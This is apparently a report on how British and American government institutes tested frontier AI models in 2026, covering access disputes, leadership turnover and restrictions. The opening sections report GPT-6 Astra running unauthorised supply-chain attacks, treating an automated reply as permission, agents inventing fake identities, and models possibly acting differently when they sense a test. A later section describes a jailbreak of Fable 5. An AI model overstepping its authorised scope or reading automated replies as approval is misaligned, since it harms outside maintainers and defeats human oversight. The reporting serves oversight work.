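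In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The models' task did not include these attacks. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked outside targets.

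Unlike the two older models, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. This is an improvement only if the agent then waits for a person to answer. An automated reply told GPT-6 Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI had described the model's conduct very differently on 3 September in its system card, the document a developer publishes about the testing of a new model. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both sets of results could be right, because a model could behave better on the staff coding work that OpenAI simulated and worse in the institute's hacking exercise,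 which ran without filters.

The institute thought the main limitation of its testing was that GPT-6 Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. This is hard to fix. Models can also be dangerously wrong about whether they are in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 often treated real targets as simulated.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out that the system card also mentioned outside evaluations in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. The details suggest that these were the institute's tests. If so, its staff had results within 37 days of discovering the July incident. The institute published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after the release began.

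That turnaround was fast, but it depended on having seen the behaviour once already. Hacking skill is easier to prepare for. The institute had tracked it since 2023 and knew roughly what a harder test should contain, even though models passed those tests sooner than it predicted. It had no equivalent plan for an agent that invents people to win an argument about code. In its September report, the institute called detecting failures that no earlier model has shown an "urgent and open technical question". In July, an alert security team and staff who could drop other work to read transcripts made up for the lack of a plan.

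### Who acted on the findings

The institute can only advise, so most of its findings needed someone else to act on them. When it published its results on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already limited the model to selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure. As far as the public record shows, the institute's tests did not cause that restriction, but they gave the British government independent evidence about a danger it would otherwise have known mainly from the company's own account. The institute also advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs, and recommended an NCSC scheme that covers these basics, but none of this was mandatory.

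After the July incident, the institute could act on its findings because its own tests were at fault. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. It also planned an independent review by METR so that it would not be the only judge of its own conduct.

The developers chose their own responses. OpenAI promised to meet national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to discuss safer testing, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*. Anthropic analysed Mythos 5's behaviour and maintained that its internal systems would have flagged the attack immediately. This may be true, but the institute has no power to make Anthropic prove it.

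OpenAI also made the decisions about GPT-6 Astra. In August it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would recommend controls to outside testers. It then concluded from its own investigation that the model had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability, and set out the safeguards such a model needed. OpenAI probably knew about the simulated supply-chain attacks when it released the model, since they appear in the system card. It is unclear whether the attacks changed anything about the release.

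The Zero Energy results also reached the public late. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and the results appeared on 1 December. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, then told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. He also urged them to deal with flaws in internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. He acknowledged that none of the advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

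Haigh expects open-weight models to reach the same level of hacking ability during 2027, and their developers will not be able to take back downloaded copies. Britain's protection against those models will depend largely on how many organisations have followed the NCSC's advice by then.

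## How Britain lost and regained access to American models

UK AISI could run these tests because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to supply the models. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model from the institute, and the press then reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold back new models until American officials had reviewed them. By mid-October the White House had reportedly dropped the request. The institute never had a legal right to the models, so British ministers could only lobby for access.

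### What the voluntary agreements promise

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Three months later, the AI Security Institute announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing. But in April 2024, Politico reported that some developers had not given the institute the early access they had promised. Both accounts could be true, because a developer could supply one model and release the next without warning.

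The British government has since signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says all three include commitments to work with it, and its home page also lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. A memorandum of understanding records what both sides intend to do and is not normally enforceable in court. Little is public about the details that matter most to testers, such as how many weeks before release they must receive a model and whether the developer must provide a version with reduced safeguards.

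In practice, the developer decides whether, when and in what form to share each model. A developer that refuses pays no fine and can still sell the model in Britain, but gives up free help from the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) credits the institute with helping companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. The institute also argues that state testers can draw on national security information, which a company's own testers usually cannot see.

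A developer's refusal could also strengthen the case for a law. In May 2026 an MP asked a minister whether voluntary commitments through the institute were still enough. In his reply, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the minister pointed to rules that apply to AI systems at the point of use and to new powers over chatbots. Such rules would not require a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

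### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and offered it only to a limited number of vetted US organisations. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* described this as the first time Britain had been left out. In June, a minister had told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief.

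Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. It did not explain why Britain had to wait. Kelly noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the institute had recently published its account of what Mythos 5 did in the July tests, but nothing public connects that account to Anthropic's decision.

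An unnamed source in the British government told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was the start of a pattern. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relayed the story, said this was unconfirmed. By August the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access, after an American export restriction in June temporarily cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most advanced models.

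Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, confirmed the gap in a September letter to the Commons Business and Trade Committee. The committee was already unhappy with the institute. Its chair, Byrne (2026), complained on 7 September in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

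De Zoete told the committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Mint reports that he also cited the institute's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra and said its relationships with developers let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

This implies that the institute can follow the field without seeing every model. That is fairly convincing for capabilities, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored within three percentage points of each other on the institute's expert hacking tasks. It is much less convincing for behaviour, because Mythos 5 acted against outsiders far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the July tests. A tester who had only the OpenAI model could have missed most of the problem. Mythos 5.1 was the successor to Mythos 5, which had behaved worst.

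### The request from Washington

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The story relies on unnamed officials: a senior administration official who explained the policy to Politico, and a British official who then confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

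Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied, since it had withheld Mythos 5.1. This is plausible, but the date of the request is not public, so Anthropic may have decided to withhold the model before receiving it.

The request concerned who tested first. The institute could still test a model before its release if American officials worked quickly, so LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* overstates the restriction by calling it a "ban". But an American review would leave the institute less time to test before release, and no time if the developer launched the model as soon as the review ended.

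It is also unclear which models the request affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Neither company had answered Kelly's questions when he published the story.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

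NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was confident the institute would be able to test the latest models, but said a country that depends on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

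Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence of a reversal, because the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. The institute's November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence, because OpenAI made that model. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute plans to run the same test on other companies' models. Narayan did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

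| Model | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Not available to UK AISI at its launch on 1 September | De Zoete, in his letter |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI tested it before its release in September | De Zoete, in his letter |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Possibly withheld before their launch on 22 September | Kelly, drawing on Politico's unnamed sources |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tests under way on 12 October | Narayan, in a speech |
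| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November, around the time of its release | UK AISI |

American policy and a pause at the institute both hindered testing that autumn. The institute had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents attacked strangers in July. It was ready to resume most of its testing only in the week of 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Even if Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the institute could not have run its riskiest tests on it for about a month, though it could have used the simulated world in which it had tested GPT-6 Astra.

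The interruption to frontier testing was less complete than Infosecurity Magazine suggested when it described the October news as a resumption. The AI Security Institute had published its findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's story.

### The American and British arguments

The official who spoke to Politico gave two reasons for the policy. One was that the United States wanted to review new models and secure its own systems before sharing them with partners. A model that can find flaws in widely used software gives whoever has it first an advantage, so it makes sense to let defenders repair their systems before more people get it.

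The official's other reason was that the developers are American companies. This is a claim about who should decide, and it would apply even if British testing carried no risk.

The security argument depends partly on how much danger the institute adds. A small group of vetted testers probably adds little when several American organisations already have the model. But the institute had failed to contain an Anthropic model weeks earlier, and an American official could reasonably have cited that as a reason for caution, although there is no sign that anyone did. The same objection would apply to the developers, since OpenAI's models had broken out of the company's own test environment.

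The official also said that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of Mythos Preview in April, before the American agency that defends critical infrastructure had access to it. Perhaps the policy began later.

The British government replied that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone, Business Standard reported. Officials also played down the effect of the request. That week Andy Burnham was at the United Nations in New York, proposing that the institute take a leading role in AI safety, while Donald Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

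Britain can also argue that American agencies gain from its tests. In late 2024 the two countries' institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. And the British findings on GPT-6 Astra concerned attacks on open-source software, which American companies use as much as British ones do. But a sceptical American official could accept all this and still want American agencies to test models first. To justify simultaneous access, Britain would have to show that its testers find problems the Americans would miss or find later.

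Some American politicians favour more sharing. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said in November that the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the other members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and Australia (Head Topics, *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*). She was criticising the June restriction, not the September request. In the same article, David Wroe of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors welcomed her comments but said he understood why Washington was careful about such powerful tools.

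### What could have replaced the lost access

The simplest substitute for early access is to test models after release, but governments would then learn about them later. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and British ministers wrote to business leaders about it on 15 April in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). They could cite the institute's tests in the letter. Without early access, they would have had to rely mainly on Anthropic's description of its own product.

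Mythos 5.1 had no general release, so British testers could not get access by waiting for one. Anthropic did sell the public Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model with stricter safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. British testers could have tried to break those safeguards as ordinary customers, but public access is a poor way to measure capability.

Open-weight models would have given the institute more freedom, because neither a company nor the White House can withhold them. The institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

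A lag of four to seven months is still long when models improve this fast. If the best models' time horizon for hacking doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, a model four months behind has about 55% of the leader's time horizon, and one seven months behind has about 36%. The institute also warned that open-weight models might not match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A Chinese open-weight model also cannot show how a particular Anthropic model will behave.

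A British developer would be harder for Washington to control. In his October speech Narayan argued that Britain needed to develop more technology itself to have a greater say over AI. The government has committed £1.6 billion to this, with £500 million for investment in British AI firms and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. By comparison, Anthropic was valued at nearly $1 trillion in September. Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned, so the White House could make the same claim over its models. Even a successful British developer could give the institute only its own models, and criminals would still use whichever models worked best.

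A law would help most when the developer itself is reluctant. The EU has been able to demand access to models since August, and Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so the condition would not have applied. If Britain required testing and the US government prohibited a company from sharing its model, the company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market. Britain might not want to force that choice, because its officials also worried about the economic damage if British businesses got the best models late.

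A more modest legal change would give the institute information, but not access to the model. Narayan said in October that the government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the effect would depend on which organisations the rules covered and how they defined an incident.

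### What the international network shares

Britain could also have asked other governments for their results. It was one of the ten original members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments formed in November 2024. The others were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members compare testing methods, work towards common standards and run joint exercises. The first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so no member had to hand over anything confidential.

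The network therefore shares mainly methods and the results of joint tests. No public evidence shows that one member has passed an unreleased model to another through the network. A developer that gives a model to one government in confidence would probably object if that government shared it with nine others.

Results are easier to share than models, but they can also be sensitive. A detailed report on how a model broke into a computer network could help an attacker do the same. Thurnherr (2025) argued in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the network, withhold others, and judge the rest case by case. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, a memo on a workshop about such institutes, also lists classified material and information-sharing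 among the issues participants raised.

The network was therefore unlikely to make up for the loss of access to Mythos 5.1. American testers would have had to share their findings on the model's most dangerous abilities while their government was still securing its own systems against those abilities. Britain might have persuaded the United States to share such findings privately, but it seems less likely that the United States would have shared them with the whole network. British staff would also have received another team's conclusions rather than the full transcripts.

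On 30 November, Burnham offered other countries the institute's "capabilities and expertise", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain can lend its specialists and teach its methods, but the offer does not include access to American models. The institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

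## The American testing centre under two administrations

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI test their new models before release, and three more developers have since signed similar agreements. CAISI never had to lobby a foreign government for access to American models. Its difficulties have come from the US government, which has changed the centre's name twice, gone through two of its directors in four months and told it to stop publishing its reviews of frontier models.

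### A change of president

The Commerce Department created CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director a few months later. She reached the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and started work with similar bodies abroad, according to Insurance Journal.

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The institute remained, but its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left about two weeks later. The director of NIST, its parent agency, had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent head when the administration began cutting the federal workforce.

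On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, or about 15% of the agency. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute could lose a much larger share because the administration was targeting workers still on probation. Probation typically lasts a year in federal agencies, and most of the institute's staff were too new to have finished it. A safety body that has just hired the specialists it needs is especially exposed to this kind of cut.

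The institute survived, and in July 2026 Transformer reported that it was still widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended.

The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have helped. At his confirmation hearing he praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted a "light-touch" system of standards like the one in cybersecurity. When he turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, he said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

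The break was smaller than Lutnick's language had suggested. On 10 June NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would stay inside the agency and become industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. The administration's AI Action Plan also gave CAISI the more political task of checking whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points and followed its censorship.

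The second renaming, in autumn 2026, seems to have been mostly about vocabulary. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), and by mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI.

### Three leaders in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he was out after four days. A department official told Mitchell that the department had "decided to move in a different direction", and her sources said Burns was still completing his entry paperwork and briefings when it picked someone else. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

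The two accounts can describe the same four days, but only the Post's gives a reason. Anthropic was then in a legal battle with the administration. It had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk.

Burns had listed his job at Anthropic on his public LinkedIn profile. If the White House really learned of it only after he started, the Commerce Department probably had not discussed his appointment with the White House beforehand.

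Governments can manage the conflict of interest in putting a former Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic's models, though there are reasonable objections to such an appointment. The chair of UK AISI sold his stake in Anthropic, and several of his senior colleagues came from companies that the institute tests. If a past job at an unpopular company disqualifies someone in Washington, CAISI will have fewer qualified candidates to choose from, and what happened to Burns may discourage some of those who remain.

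His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and spent more than three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He had resigned by 20 July. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* quoted a Commerce official saying that Fall's appointment was always intended to be temporary.

That may be true, but the department did not say the post was temporary in April, when it announced that Fall would serve "as the next Director" and praised the leadership he would bring. It also did not say why he had resigned, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). If the post was temporary, the government had planned for CAISI to change leaders twice within months of the Mythos announcement.

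Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had become director of NIST only on 30 June and kept that job. In July the department said it expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". The post was still vacant 16 weeks later, on 8 November, and there has been no public sign of an appointment since.

An acting director can keep scheduled tests running, but responding to a novel risk also requires a leader to decide which planned work to drop, press a developer for access and persuade senior officials to listen. Raman would have to do this while running all of NIST, whose budget is 185 times CAISI's.

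### What CAISI can still test

On 5 May 2026, when Fall was new in the job, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes an arrangement that is, on paper, close to what a tester would want:

- CAISI can test models before release and continue to assess them afterwards.
- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
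- The agreements support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use questions about weapons that they could not put to a model on an ordinary computer.
- Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which dates from the Biden administration.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. If most of them came after the August 2024 agreements, it averaged about two a month. The total is a poor measure of their depth, because a quick check counts the same as a study lasting several weeks.

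The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also remained in place, though CAISI renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. NIST did not say which terms changed. The agreement with xAI added a company that had not taken part under Biden, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up to help with the institute's guidelines but Elon Musk's AI businesses did not.

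Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented the May agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for fast innovation without guardrails. Within a week, the Commerce Department deleted its announcement of the agreements, and nobody explained why. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the link first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's website.

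The deletion does not seem to have ended the agreements. Two sources told Transformer in the summer that CAISI was testing frontier models as it always had. Still, a developer deciding how much to share with CAISI could reasonably wonder whether the rest of the government supported the arrangement.

### The halt in publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to continue testing and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group a job CAISI was already doing.

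The instruction came amid worry that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But a tester can publish scores without methods that would help an attacker, so this worry is a better reason for careful editing than for a complete halt.

Both parties objected. On 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and pointed to CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

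Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August (Khanna, 2026). He asked why the department had blocked the reports, why it had removed details of the testing agreements, and why Burns and Fall had left. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although Trump had asked for such coverage in his Action Plan.

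His letter also shows that the halt was not complete. It cites a late-July assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in which CAISI and UK AISI jointly found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

| Type of result | What the public has seen since June 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of American frontier models | Paused | Gizmodo, relaying the Wall Street Journal |
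| Hacking by Kimi K3 | Published in July, with UK AISI | Khanna |
| Propaganda and censorship in Chinese models | Missing from the latest evaluations | Khanna |
| How much models help with risky chemistry | Published in October by the company Scale AI | FedScoop |

The chemistry results come from DualChem, a set of 600 questions on a subject the government chose. Scale AI developed it under an agreement with CAISI dating from February 2025, the month Elizabeth Kelly left. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use.

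CAISI's research continued through two changes of name, and some of it still reached the public through partners such as Scale. But Scale is a poor substitute for an official publisher. It sells testing services to governments and companies, so it would have commercial reasons to be careful about embarrassing a developer.

The halt makes it harder to judge how good CAISI is. Transformer found that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or reported its findings only confidentially. Outsiders can't tell which, and neither can most members of Congress deciding whether to give it more money.

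### A small part of NIST

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, less than a fifth of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI research and measurement, and about half a percent of the $1.85 billion it gave NIST overall. The dollar figures come from an April letter in which 26 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urged Congress to increase the funding.

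Even if CAISI spent the whole $10 million on staff, it could employ only 30 people at an average of about $330,000 each, including benefits, and would have nothing left for computers. The loan from the federal technology fund eases this for only two years.

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that CAISI has also lost staff, but gives no number. In a team of about 30, five departures would be a sixth of the staff and might include the only person who knew how to run a particular test.

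OpenAI has asked for CAISI to receive more money and support. A predictable federal tester may suit the company better than sudden decisions by the White House. In a letter of 3 August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked which agencies evaluate models and decide on restrictions, and what roles seven named agencies, including CAISI, play.

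### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

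A Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns lost his job. If the official is right, the October plan made an existing arrangement more formal.

On 8 November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources in both reports are anonymous, and neither report establishes whether the three officials actually moved.

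Cairncross had left his post by 20 November. A person close to the White House said that Trump had fired him, days after technology failures disrupted banks and more than 18,000 flights, but Axios reported that he left amicably because he did not want to serve another two years. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, replaced him temporarily, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). It is not publicly known whether CAISI's officials now report to her, to Kratsios alone or to Raman.

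The case for the White House link is that CAISI's findings had little influence from inside the Commerce Department, as the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models showed. An evaluator who works near White House officials can answer their questions the same afternoon and correct a mistaken claim before anyone acts on it, which would shorten the last two response steps, reporting and action.

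There is little evidence that the link would also bring money, as some people told the Associated Press it might. The White House had asked Congress to nearly double CAISI's budget months before the October plan, so it could support CAISI's staff without managing them.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result. But Cairncross helped stop CAISI from publishing in June, and four months later the administration planned to have CAISI's senior staff report to him. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

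Political interference could also hurt a company. The White House reportedly removed Burns because he had worked for Anthropic. If CAISI now reported a serious danger in an Anthropic model, the company could say the finding was political, and many people would believe the company even if the tests were sound. Developers supply their models voluntarily, so CAISI needs them to trust its results.

So far, the evidence supports the fear that CAISI's findings will be muted more than the hope that it will gain influence. That evidence comes more from the halt in publication than from the move itself. UK AISI has also been close to the head of government since July, but it still published an unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra in September. If CAISI could publish again, outsiders could compare its results with those of UK AISI and independent testers, and would have some chance of noticing political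 influence.

Reporting to the White House also ties CAISI to the careers of a few officials. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and the treasury secretary. Cairncross left office no more than 39 days after the plan to give him CAISI's senior staff became public. CAISI would depend less on who wins such disputes if it had a basis in statute or a settled place in a department.

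CAISI's role in the administration's newer plans is also unclear. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate government work on AI. None of the other members he named came from NIST. At a meeting on 12 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and the group's vice chair, discussed progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Writing standards is traditionally NIST's job, so CAISI's staff may be doing some of this work, but Michael represents it publicly.

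Leading AI companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to check whether they are keeping their promises, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role this leaves for government testing. One answer is that a company can dismiss an auditor it hired but not CAISI's staff, although it can stop giving them models.

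Congress may soon get more answers. When Khanna asked his questions in August, the Democrats were in the minority and could not force Lutnick to reply. They won both chambers in November's elections, and from January they will run the committees that can issue subpoenas.

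## How Washington restricted new models in June and July 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market with a letter based on export law. CAISI, which is part of the department, has no power to do this itself. The letter was one of four steps that American officials took that summer because AI models were getting much better at hacking, and CAISI led none of them.

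### The executive order of 2 June

The first step, an executive order, followed months of argument within the administration. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes a dispute between officials who feared AI-assisted cyberattacks and others who feared regulation, and says the April release of Mythos Preview helped change the administration's approach. The Next Web reported that Donald Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

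The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", chosen jointly with the government, and later to the public. The draft had allowed 90 days of early access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

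The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend critical infrastructure, had to consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, and BGR found that even this requirement was added late. The order cites no test results. Its benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerous in some unexpected way would not count as "covered".

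The section on the framework says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of new models. But a later section preserves departments' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work.

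At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, and gave no reason, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

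Lutnick may have intended the nationality rule to force the models' complete withdrawal. Backlist reproduces a reporter's post saying that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Lutnick the company could not keep the model available, and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point." This account is second-hand and may not be accurate.

The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. By prompting Fable 5 in a certain way, they got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including the ability to find previously unknown flaws. Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government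 directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day. The company said the flaws it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

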